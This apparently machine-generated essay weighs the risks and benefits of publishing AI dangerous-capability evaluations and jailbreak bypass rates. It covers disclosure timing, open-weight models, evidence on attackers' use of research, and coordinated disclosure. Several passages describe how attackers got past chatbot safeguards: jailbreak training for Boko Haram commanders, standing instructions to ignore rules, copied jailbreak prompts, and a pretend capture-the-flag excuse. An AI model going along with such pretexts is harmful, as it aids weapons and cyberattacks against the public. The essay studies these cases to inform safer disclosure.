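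Officials would learn more from a severity score than from a percentage, and the score need not reveal the method. But developers may assign the score themselves, and they would prefer to rate their own flaws low. Publishing a high score for ease of discovery before the flaw is fixed would also be unwise, because attackers would learn that a short search is likely to succeed.

### When to publish

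The Forum's rule is to tell the developer first and wait for a fix or a set time, such as 12 months. The rule could cover a bypass rate as well as a method, because the Forum would also hold back publication of findings that point to an exploitable weakness until the developer has fixed it.

Telling the developer first works only if the developer has someone to receive the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose staff find such flaws for a living, so he has experience of the problem and a stake in it. About a month before the article appeared, Anthropic had announced a reporting programme for Fable 5, but only for jailbreaks related to hacking. Researchers also have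 to report a jailbreak to every company whose models it works on, because attackers would otherwise switch to a model that hasn't been fixed.

A fixed date gives a slow developer a reason to hurry. But 12 months is a long time to wait for a model on a company's own servers. Anthropic dealt with Amazon's technique in under three weeks. After a year, many customers will have moved to a newer model, so the old rate will no longer help them choose. It is usually better to publish soon after a confirmed fix, and to use the fixed date only if no fix has been confirmed by then.

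Evaluators could also publish the rate and never release the method. This protects against attackers who would adapt an old method to get around a narrow fix, but it means outsiders can't repeat the test. An independent tester can partly make up for that. According to Anthropic, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A bypass rate and number of attempts published by CAISI itself would have been more useful, because readers could have compared them with results for other models.

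For a hosted model, the best compromise is probably to publish the rates from before and after the fix, with the number of attempts and the cost, and to keep the method private for as long as variations on it might work.

### Why waiting for a fix fails for open-weight models

A fix for an open-weight model doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded, so an attacker can keep using an old one. Open-weight models also lack many of the protections that helped with Fable 5, because a person running a model on their own computer can leave out the classifier, and nobody can monitor or ban them.

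Delaying publication can still be useful if the same method works on hosted models, which Bowen and colleagues warn it may. Evaluators should then tell the developers of those models and wait for them to act before publishing. After the developers have acted, further secrecy protects only the copies that nobody can fix, and only until someone else finds the method.

The bypass rate matters much less for open-weight models, because attackers can remove the safeguards instead of bypassing them. Bowen and colleagues retrained models from Meta's Llama 3 family to stop refusing and found that the retrained models answered chemistry questions about as accurately as before. An open-weight model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests may be little safer than one that refuses 30%, and publishing either figure alone could falsely reassure buyers and officials. Evaluators should publish at least the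 overall danger level of the version without safeguards, because any attacker willing to retrain the model can create that version.

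## What is known about malicious actors' use of published research

An attacker could use a published list of failed tasks, an elicitation method, a ranking of models or a bypass rate. Whether any attacker has done so is a question of fact. People often answer it with evidence for a different claim, so it helps to grade each claim separately:

- Attackers use AI. The evidence is strong and comes from interviews, criminal forums and AI companies' own records.
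- Attackers read scientific literature. A captured message proves this for al-Qaeda, but the reading seems to have achieved little.
- Attackers reuse published security flaws and hacking tools. The evidence is very strong and includes measurements on millions of computers.
- Attackers use AI evaluation reports. None of the studies and threat reports described below documents a single case. The closest they come is a discussion on criminal forums of what Anthropic had said about Mythos.

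### Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme

On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, that their enemies' worries had alerted him to biological weapons. After the American invasion of Afghanistan, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul from someone who said they had been stolen from Atif's office, and he later published the message in *The Atlantic*. René Pita, a specialist in chemical defence, and Rohan Gunaratna, a terrorism researcher, quote it at length in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program*.

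Al-Zawahiri had read most of a book about such weapons. He wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make. The book led him to other sources, and he attached a list that included articles from *Science*, *The Journal of Immunology* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. This is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard, and it also shows that a terrorist leader looked for scientific papers.

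Al-Zawahiri's message to Atif doesn't show that the papers taught al-Qaeda how to make anything. RAND's *Living Framework* states that al-Zawahiri started the programme in 2001 and replicated methods from the three journals. But Pita and Gunaratna date the start to May 1999, and in the message al-Zawahiri was still asking Atif to find someone who could get the articles. He also thought that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way".

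Al-Qaeda found a specialist, the Pakistani microbiologist Rauf Ahmed. Rauf went to Europe to look for a strain of anthrax that causes disease, failed to get one, and complained about a lack of money. The programme's early budget was only $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri dismissed Rauf in 2000. Rauf's successor, Yazid Sufaat, had a bachelor's degree and worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it.

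Accounts differ on how far the two men got. Harmouch (2026) says in *The Washington Quarterly* that they obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them. But Rauf reported failure in his own letters, which are better evidence, at least for him. Any strains they obtained also may not have been dangerous, since a harmless strain for making vaccines was available in Kabul.

It is also unclear whose worries al-Zawahiri had noticed. Pita and Gunaratna suggest they were those of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, thought al-Qaeda became interested because of Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway. In both accounts, something other than a scientific paper started the programme, and al-Zawahiri turned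 to the papers after he was already interested.

The warnings may even have misled him, since he came to believe the weapons were simple to make, but his group then spent two years failing to make them. An evaluation report that exaggerated a model's abilities might similarly attract people to a project they couldn't finish. This is somewhat reassuring, but a group that starts a project because of a mistaken belief can still get better at it.

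### Aum Shinrikyo and hands-on skill

Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than al-Qaeda's programme, and Japanese law gave religious organisations tax exemptions and some protection from the state. The cult's attempt to use anthrax still failed. According to Pita and Gunaratna, it acquired only a harmless vaccine strain. In the summer of 1993 its members tried to spread this strain from the top of a building in Tokyo, but the preparation they used was so poor that the drops tended to fall straight to the ground.

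Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned former members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, for a 2011 study published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They attribute much of the cult's failure to make effective biological weapons to a lack of tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill. The cult did better with chemical weapons.

The case supports the view that reading is not enough, even for a rich group with trained scientists. But a good adviser might have noticed some of Aum's mistakes, and a chatbot could now give such advice. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that several people who work on biological risk cite the cult because AI might lower the barriers for a similar group. Their argument is about uplift from models, whereas someone who had read only an evaluation report would have been in much the same position as Aum's scientists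 were with their textbooks.

### Published flaws and hacking tools

Hacking provides much better data, because attacks are common and leave files behind. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș searched records from 11 million Windows computers for files that exploited known software flaws, then checked whether each file had appeared before or after the flaw became public.

"Before We Knew It: An Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks in the Real World" (2012) identified 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were publicly disclosed, including 11 not previously known to have been exploited that early. These attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks using a flaw increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

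This is strong evidence that attackers act on published technical information, but the counts can't show how much of the increase came from the published text itself. The software's maker often releases a fix at about the same time, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Some attackers may also have used a flaw sparingly while it was secret and more freely once it was public. The counts also measure the number of attacks rather than the harm, and one secret attack on a ministry may do more damage than thousands of clumsy ones on home computers.

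Attackers reuse published tools as well. Paul Litvak (2020), then at the security company Intezer, collected 129 openly released hacking tools and searched malware for their code. He found that many groups had used it, from ordinary criminals to government hackers. They seldom used tools that took more expertise to understand, even powerful ones.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) explains that criminals on underground forums rarely invent new kinds of attack, because they lack the money, skills and equipment for research. Academics, security companies and governments invent most of these, and criminals adapt the results, usually as ready-made scripts they can run without understanding.

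This is a good reason for evaluators to be careful about releasing working code, and a much weaker one for withholding results.

### AI hacking tools released in 2025 and 2026

Criminals have noticed the newer tools that combine AI with hacking software. In September 2025 the security company Check Point reported forum posts about HexStrike AI, an openly released program that lets a chatbot run hacking tools. The posters claimed to be using it against flaws in Citrix software that had become public only days earlier.

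Sophos found similar posts in April 2026. One forum member encouraged others to misuse legitimate tools by describing Metatron, a free assistant that runs on the user's own computer and helps test a network's security. On another forum, an administrator advertised PolyEngine, a program meant to hide malware from antivirus software. The wording was almost identical to that of a post on X from the day before, which linked to the code. A seller also offered an updated version of Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool, with a connection to Claude.

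News of a tool can travel fast, and in PolyEngine's case it reached the forum within a day. None of the cases shows how well the tools worked. Sophos did not validate the sellers' claims, and someone who posts "I used this against Citrix" may be advertising or boasting. The developers had released all of these as tools, not as part of a dangerous capability evaluation.

### Cybercrime forums

Hughes and colleagues at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde carried out the largest study of how members of cybercrime forums use AI. They searched CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, by keyword and found 97,895 threads about AI from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. The team later added data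 up to July 2026.

The researchers found much interest in AI but little benefit from it for hacking. Members used chatbots mainly to run social media bots, mass-produce web pages and help with romance fraud. Skilled programmers saved some time on routine code, while beginners often couldn't tell what had gone wrong when the code failed. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new software flaw. From January 2026 many more members adopted Claude for programming, but mostly for generic tasks, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it.

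The University of Edinburgh announced in May 2026 that the findings had passed peer review. That review can't have covered the data from the following two months, so the conclusions about 2026 deserve a little less confidence.

Forum members wanted jailbreaks. Before late 2024, jailbreaks often worked on mainstream chatbots. After that, a method usually worked for only a few days or a week, and many people switched to open-weight models, on which old methods keep working. Sellers also offered "uncensored" chatbots, but most were less original than they sounded. One group of developers admitted that its product was just an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could match it with a well-known jailbreak.

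The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two such products. The security company Cato Networks found that the sellers had built them on Grok and Mixtral, an open-weight model, by adding standing instructions to ignore the usual rules. The article also mentions a jailbreak that security researchers published in May 2025 and said worked 90% of the time. That jailbreak can't have been the source of either product, because one seller had advertised in October 2024 and the other in February 2025.

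Hughes and colleagues describe no thread about an evaluation report, although their search was broad enough to find one, since it included "AI", "Claude" and "model". But they were studying how criminals use AI rather than what criminals read, so they had no particular reason to write such threads down. Suppose 50 of the 97,895 threads had discussed an evaluation report. If the 20,000 extra discussions were typical, the researcher would have come across about ten of those 50.

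Forum members may also learn of evaluations second-hand. Hughes and colleagues note that much of the talk about AI crime repeated stories from the cybersecurity press. Sophos found established members debating Anthropic's claims about Mythos after the April announcement, some of them sceptically. This shows that an AI company's account of its own tests reached criminals and interested them, but Sophos did not report anyone changing a plan or choosing a model because of it.

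### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members said that both main factions had set up units to put fighters' questions to chatbots. The questions covered explosives, captured weapons, tactics and what had gone wrong in past attacks.

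The Nigerian army dug trenches to stop attackers on motorcycles. A former commander told Juelich, "We saw in a movie how motorcycles can jump over bridges." According to The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle*, the group asked a chatbot how to do this, modified the motorcycles and practised over its own trenches. Some riders died in practice before an attack succeeded. The group got the idea from a film and some of the technical advice from a chatbot, and published research had no obvious part in the attack.

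Juelich also learned how members got past safeguards. Trainers linked to Islamic State visited the camps between 2023 and 2025, brought laptops, and taught selected commanders how to write prompts and jailbreak models. One session had 30 to 50 participants. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users could ask the trainers for help or switch accounts. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* adds that the instructors came from Iraq, Afghanistan, North Africa and elsewhere.

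None of these accounts mentions an evaluation report. However, Juelich interviewed the pupils, who might not have known whether their teachers had learned a technique by trial and error, on a forum or from a research paper. The German broadcaster DW reports that researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, have seen extremists on Telegram share prompts and links to their conversations with chatbots. A technique shared this way could pass through several groups, and its later users might not know where it came from.

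The former members named six chatbots, among them Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, so they evidently hadn't settled on the one that refused least. Daniel Byman, a terrorism expert at Georgetown University, told the reporters that terrorist groups were "mixing and matching" systems to avoid safeguards. A group with several accounts can do this by trial and error, without a published ranking.

Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and former members may exaggerate or misremember. The date of the last interviews is also uncertain. Modern Ghana puts it in mid-2025, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) says the interviews continued into 2026. But many details came from several people in rival factions, so the basic finding that the group used chatbots for military purposes is fairly secure.

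### AI companies' threat reports

AI companies can see what their users type, so they are best placed to notice someone copying from a paper. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to extort 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime* contrasts this with the forum study, which found no such pattern among ordinary cybercriminals. The two findings are compatible because one capable but atypical attacker can do a lot of damage.

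Anthropic reported that November that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude. According to Hughes and colleagues' summary of the company's account, the hackers used it to run off-the-shelf open-source tools on a larger scale, not to invent new methods. If one trusts Anthropic's unpublished data, the case is good evidence that attackers use AI and reuse security tools, but it is not evidence that the hackers had read a system card.

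In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google's security researchers reported that a few people had copied publicly available jailbreak prompts, changed the last line to ask for something like ransomware, and pasted them into Gemini, which refused. Some attackers therefore copy public prompts, at least when it takes no effort. Of the available reports, this one comes closest to tracing an attacker's method to its source, but Google did not say whether the prompts first appeared in research papers or on social media, where jailbreaks are also common.

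In November 2025, Google reported that a hacker linked to China had gotten help from Gemini by claiming to be in a capture-the-flag contest, a game in which people break into practice systems. Evaluators use the same kind of exercise to test models' hacking abilities. But students and professionals have played these games for decades, so the hacker could have thought of the excuse without reading an evaluation report.

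These reports have their own biases. Companies choose which cases to publish, and they can't observe people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present a small experiment by criminals as a major trend. An AI company might also prefer not to disclose that its system card had helped someone attack it.

### Why the lack of known cases is weak evidence

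Before Juelich's study, most experts thought that jihadists used AI mainly for propaganda. These experts had relied on what groups posted online, and propaganda is the use of AI that groups want people to see. Boko Haram started using chatbots in 2023, but the public learned the details only in July 2026, after a researcher who had spent almost a decade on the subject persuaded former members to talk. Evaluators could be making the same mistake if they treat the lack of known cases as proof that attackers ignore their reports.

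Failed plots are especially hard to study because someone who reads a report, tries a method and gives up will probably never come to anyone's attention. Successful spies also have good reason to keep quiet. Forums over-represent people who are unskilled, talkative or selling something, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see closed groups. Researchers therefore see the least of those best able to use a technical report.

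Attackers also rarely record where they learned a technique. Even if police find a jailbreak on a suspect's laptop, they may not be able to tell whether it came from a paper, from a forum post that copied the paper, or from someone who thought of it independently. Evaluators also collect jailbreaks from forums and test them, so a jailbreak in a paper may have come from a forum first.

If each use of an evaluation report by an attacker had a 5% chance of being discovered and made public, there would be a 60% chance of no known case after ten uses, but only a 0.6% chance after 100. The lack of known cases would then be decent evidence against widespread use and almost none against rare use. If the chance of discovery were 0.5%, there would still be about a 60% chance of no known case after 100 uses.

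Hughes and colleagues argue that if criminals had made real gains with AI, a market in guides and tools would have appeared on the forums. This reasoning works for a jailbreak that someone can sell, but much less well for a fact such as which model scores highest, because a reader can use the fact without buying or selling anything. The share of attackers who use a report, an input to the expected-harm calculation, therefore remains unmeasured.

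### How monitoring could settle the question

The easiest step would be to search the existing data again. Academics can get access to CrimeBB under licence, so researchers could search it for the phrase "system card", the names of dangerous capability benchmarks, links to evaluation papers and passages copied from those papers. They should check the date of each match, because a jailbreak that appears on a forum before it appears in a paper can't have come from the paper. They should also search for mentions of news stories about evaluations, or they would miss people who had read only the news coverage.

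Evaluators and AI companies could run a stronger test of whether malicious actors copy published prompts. Evaluators could put distinctive but harmless wording into the example prompts they publish, and companies could search for that wording in the records of accounts they have banned for serious misuse.

Evaluators could measure the effect of publication by taking 20 jailbreaks that a company has already blocked, publishing ten chosen at random and keeping the other ten private. If banned accounts tried the published ones 60 times and the private ones twice, publication would probably have caused most of those attempts. The evaluators would have to choose jailbreaks that don't work on open-weight models.

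Such a test would miss people who understand a method and rewrite it in their own words. Interviews with former members of armed groups or convicted hackers could help with these cases. Researchers could ask where each technique came from and whether the person had read or heard about tests of AI models. If none of 27 people had, the true share among similar people would probably be below about 10%. Interviews with trainers and members of the AI units would be more informative, since Boko Haram's ordinary fighters generally weren't allowed to use the tools.

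Police, AI companies and government institutes could also record the source of the method in each case they investigate, choosing from a short list: the attacker's own idea, another person, a forum, a news story, an academic paper, an evaluation report or unknown. They would need to count the unknowns, because investigators would learn little from 1,000 cases if 950 had unknown sources. If investigators traced 1,000 methods and found that none came from an evaluation report, the true share among cases of that kind would probably be below 0.3%, and evaluators could publish their methods with much less worry. If even a handful of serious attackers had worked from the same report, evaluators would know which details to stop publishing.

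## What defenders and policymakers gain from publication

The benefits of publishing evaluations are nearly as hard to trace as the harms. Officials and companies seldom say which document changed their minds, and a decision that follows a finding may have other causes. For a few decisions, though, the record is detailed enough to ask whether people acted on a headline result, a full account of a test or a private briefing.

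### Anthropic's safeguards in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) write that the model's biological abilities were the main reason for these protections. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations of the model and decided that it could not clearly rule out the danger.

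This is the clearest link between tests and a decision, but publication didn't cause the decision, because Anthropic had the full results before anyone outside could read its report. Earlier publications may have helped, since one of the tests was a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, but SecureBio could have supplied the test privately.

Publication let outsiders judge the decision. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified, although they could make little sense of some of its tests. In a trial of how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon, participants with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%, which nobody can reach if the maximum is 100%. Anthropic didn't give the maximum, though doing so would have been harmless and cleared up the confusion.

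### Casagrande's White House briefing

In spring 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a dozen test tubes onto the White House grounds. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the tubes held ingredients that could start a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Casagrande's company, Gryphon Scientific, had red-teamed Anthropic's models, and Anthropic let him tell the government what he had found.

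Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, bought the synthetic DNA for the demonstration. Bloomberg's article names Claude as the chatbot involved, while an account on the MIT Media Lab's website says Esvelt asked ChatGPT.

The officials saw a demonstration, not a published method. A vivid demonstration can persuade people who aren't able to judge it. Chemjobber (2024), a chemist responding to Bloomberg's article, complained in *Biological weapons from AI?* that it was "easy to fool non-scientists" with synthetic DNA, and wrote that university libraries were probably a better source for anyone who wanted a weapon. Bloomberg's article noted that the materials weren't infectious without technical laboratory work. There is no record of whether anyone raised this point at the briefing.

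In December 2023, Casagrande gave senators a summary of what he could share publicly (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*). His team had written several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon, and had asked the models each one at least ten times. The models answered almost all of them accurately "at least sometimes". That result is weaker than it sounds, because a model that is right only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of giving at least one correct answer in ten attempts. Senators needed the average accuracy to know how good the models were, and disclosing it would have revealed nothing sensitive.

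The statement also gave an early result from what appears to be the RAND planning study described earlier. Casagrande said that teams with a model had planned the operational side significantly better than teams with only the internet, though he called the finding preliminary. In the results RAND published in 2024, the difference was not statistically significant, so anyone who had relied on his statement could see that the evidence was weaker than they had been told. RAND showed this by publishing averages and significance tests, without releasing the plans or the names of the models.

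Some of Casagrande's work for Anthropic required details that only Anthropic needed. Gryphon asked more than 20 biosecurity experts which kinds of misuse mattered most and what knowledge people would lack in attempting them, so that Anthropic could train its models not to help. The public statement named only broad categories.

### Plans to screen DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check whether an order contains a dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a framework for this screening. It came a few months after Casagrande's briefing, but there is no good evidence that the briefing led to it. A 2026 RAND commentary retells the briefing and adds that policymakers "have taken note", but the plans it cites are from 2025.

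Mandatory screening was also proposed long before chatbots existed. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, biosecurity experts had recommended it for decades, and the US health department first issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Concern about AI probably explains why screening was included in an order about AI. In July 2023 Dario Amodei told the Senate that AI systems might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks within two to three years. He added that officials whom Anthropic had briefed found the results "disquieting", as Fox News reported. Officials therefore had a general warning from public testimony and details from private briefings, with no visible role for published methods.

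If Casagrande's box did influence the executive order, the DNA purchase may have mattered more than the chatbot's role. Esvelt bought the DNA without difficulty, which is a weakness in screening whether a person or a chatbot chooses what to buy.

The policy has since stalled. President Trump revoked Biden's order. His 2025 AI Action Plan supported screening and called for a way for DNA companies to share data about suspicious customers, and a revised framework was due that August, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A year later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the administration had delayed replacing key directives. The White House's biosecurity staff had also shrunk, and at times included nobody who worked only on biosecurity. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed an open letter calling for a law to require screening, but Congress had not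 passed one by late October (Hindustan Times).

Officials don't seem to be waiting for a more detailed evaluation. The staff losses also show a weakness of private briefings, since the people briefed may leave. Their successors can still read Casagrande's written statement.

### The British biosecurity laboratory

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly access to their models and computing. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) justifies the lab on the general grounds that more capable AI creates new biological risks and could lower barriers to harmful activity, but it cites no evaluation.

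The UK government didn't really need published evaluation results to justify its planned biosecurity laboratory. The laboratory will start with earlier detection of outbreaks and faster development of vaccines and treatments, which are useful whichever step of an attack an AI model helps with, and against natural diseases too. Ministers may also have seen confidential results from UK AISI, which tests models before release. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that the same funding package gave UK AISI more new money than the laboratory, so the government is also paying for its own evidence.

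Some arguments for new policies cite published scores. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former defence official, argues for a centre where the US government and AI companies could share classified information, and supports this with a finding that models outperformed 94% of expert virologists. She adds that the test measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. To see that limit, readers need to know at least what kind of test produced the score.

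### What developers leave out, and why

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about whether they had done any. Multiple-choice and similar benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg could interpret only these benchmark results with any confidence, because the benchmarks had published descriptions of their questions and methods. Readers had to trust the company's account of most of the other tests.

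Ho and Berg accept that companies have good reasons to hide some details, but think hazard is "unlikely to be the full story". Companies also left out the range of possible scores, who did the red-teaming and whether the elicitation was good enough, most of which an attacker could do little with.

Reed and colleagues compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM checklist, which allows a rough test of how much hazard explains what companies leave out. If one company publishes an item and another omits it for nearly the same test, hazard is a poor excuse for the omission. On the virology test, Google DeepMind gave the margin of error for Gemini 2.5 Pro's score but not the scores of human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no margins of error for their models. Between them the companies met most of the criteria at least in part, but no single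 Gemini test met more than five of the 19 that applied to it, and no Claude test met more than 11 of 23. Much of what each company left out was therefore material that a competitor had published.

Reed and colleagues discuss three of the criteria that no company met:

- Example questions. Hazard could explain their absence, but OpenAI had printed a redacted example in 2024.
- Full details of elicitation. These might help attackers, or be commercially valuable.
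- What results would have changed the company's conclusion. A company might prefer to weigh all the evidence together, but hazard explains very little here. An attacker learns almost nothing from a statement that the company would have raised its risk level if the model had beaten experts on four tests out of five.

The sample was only three reports, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. This evidence suggests that hazard explains why the reports omit some questions and methods, but explains few of their other omissions.

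### Errors that readers can find

Published details help readers catch mistakes that the evaluators missed or didn't mention. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues compared its six test scores with those of human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison favors Gemini on the virology test because the humans took a harder version, which readers know only because descriptions of both versions were published.

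Ho and Berg found a different problem in ProtocolQA, a benchmark in which models look for errors that its designers inserted into public laboratory instructions. A real attacker could look up the correct instructions. A high score may therefore be weaker evidence of danger than it seems, and nobody could have noticed this from the score alone.

Secrecy most hinders comparison between companies. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, although Ho and Berg considered the two companies' models about equally capable overall. If Anthropic had shared the trial privately with OpenAI or an outside group, either could have tested o4-mini without making the trial public.

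### Defenders outside the room

Small companies and poorer governments rarely get private briefings. Hersman writes that "profound knowledge gaps" separate the United States and Britain from most other countries, and she expects them to widen because foreigners have limited access to the best models. Even the centre she proposes would rely on a small group of US citizens with security clearance and bring in allies later.

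These outsiders need different things. A health ministry deciding whether to make DNA sellers screen their orders needs to know roughly how dangerous current models are, and a published risk level is enough. A small developer testing its own model needs to know how to build and grade a test, and whether it can trust the results. A good public description of a method might replace a specialist the developer can't afford to hire.

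It is unclear how many small developers would use a published evaluation method. The four companies that had published nothing about biological testing could already read how others had done it. Some may have tested privately, but others may have skipped testing more from a lack of interest than a lack of instructions.

### Are summaries and private sharing enough?

People who are cautious about publication argue that nearly all these gains come from high-level results, and that those who need more detail can get it privately. The cases mostly support this argument.

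| Case | What people seem to have acted on | What published detail added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safeguards, 2025 | Its own full results | Outsiders could judge the decision |
| White House briefing, 2023 | A private demonstration | Nothing at the time |
| DNA screening | Old expert advice and general warnings about AI | No visible part |
| British laboratory, 2026 | A general statement of risk | No visible part |

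These are the famous cases, though, and they involve people with good access. Newspapers don't report on a programmer at a small company who reads a paper and fixes a filter. The table also shows only what led people to act, not whether they were right. The RAND study and the o3 virology score both gave readers a false impression until someone published more numbers.

Private reviewers could in principle catch such errors, but they often have little time or information. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators usually get days rather than weeks. UK AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper argues that companies should share more of their internal results, methods and safeguard details, so that evaluators miss fewer dangerous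 abilities and raise fewer false alarms. If an evaluator leaked this material, it could help attackers get past a model's safeguards, so the paper suggests precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire, logs of who opened which file, and rooms where reviewers read documents on site.

A few well-informed reviewers may still find fewer flaws than a larger group with less information. Suppose five private reviewers see everything, and each has a 10% chance of noticing a certain flaw. The chance that at least one notices it is 41%. If 50 outsiders read a published summary and each has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one notices is 64%. The comparison depends entirely on these invented numbers, and some flaws can't be seen in any summary. But it suggests that private reviewers and outside readers find different errors, so one group is a poor substitute for the other.

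The cautious reply therefore seems right about working prompts, complete test sets and dangerous protocols, because readers didn't need them to be public in any of the cases. It is wrong if it means that a headline result is enough, because readers also needed averages, margins of error, human scores and a description of the test, and those details are mostly harmless.

### Telling defenders first

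O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose a way to give defenders the details of a dual-use capability before attackers learn that it exists. People can use such a capability to cause serious harm, and sometimes to prevent it. O'Brien and colleagues borrowed from computer security and revised their proposal as they interviewed 66 experts.

A "finder", such as a developer or outside evaluator, reports the capability to a coordinator, ideally in the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders who can act on them, including government agencies, other AI companies and DNA-synthesis firms. The defenders check the finding and prepare before the public hears about it.

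In one of their hypothetical examples, a company discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The government's cybersecurity agency confirms the result, and other agencies use the model to find and fix the weaknesses. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos followed much the same order, but without a government coordinator.

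Telling defenders about a capability before the public helps only while attackers either don't know about it or can't get a model that has it. Suppose defenders need six months to prepare, and attackers, who already have a suitable model, need two months to act on a public report. Immediate publication would leave defenders unprepared for four months after attackers are ready. Telling defenders four months before the public would close that gap. If attackers learn about the capability after one month anyway, the gap would be three months.

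Apollo Research wants developers to share early signs of a dangerous ability as soon as they find them, before release. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes a pilot in which AI companies tell each other about risks and remedies. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends a coordination centre for flaws, partly because the same flaw can affect many companies' models and the finder may not know all the companies affected.

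Private reporting faces large legal and practical obstacles. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies feared leaks of trade secrets, and that testers could break the law merely by confirming some results. There was also no clear place in government to send a voluntary report. People who find a problem but have no trusted channel for reporting it may publish too early, so a good private channel could prevent some hazardous publications. Two years later, Hersman still saw no established channel for biology. She warned that companies risk penalties if they share findings covered by export controls, so saying nothing can be safer.

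*An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, later suggested that Congress make the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security the coordinator and require developers to report. The bureau had already been collecting some reports under Biden's executive order, but such a system can easily disappear if it rests on an order rather than a law.

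Under coordinated disclosure, defenders whom the coordinator doesn't know or doesn't trust would get nothing until publication. O'Brien and colleagues propose letting the United States warn allies and other affected governments, but small developers and governments on bad terms with Washington would probably wait the longest. Coordinated disclosure therefore works better for timing publication than for replacing it.

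### How to find out whether detail helps

Researchers could take a harmless evaluation report, plant a mistake in the test it describes, and ask readers whether they trust the conclusion. Some readers would see only the headline result, others the averages and a description of the test, and others the full methods. If 30% of one group and 60% of another spotted the mistake, a study with about 42 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers could also give a few private reviewers complete access to see whether they catch what the larger groups miss.

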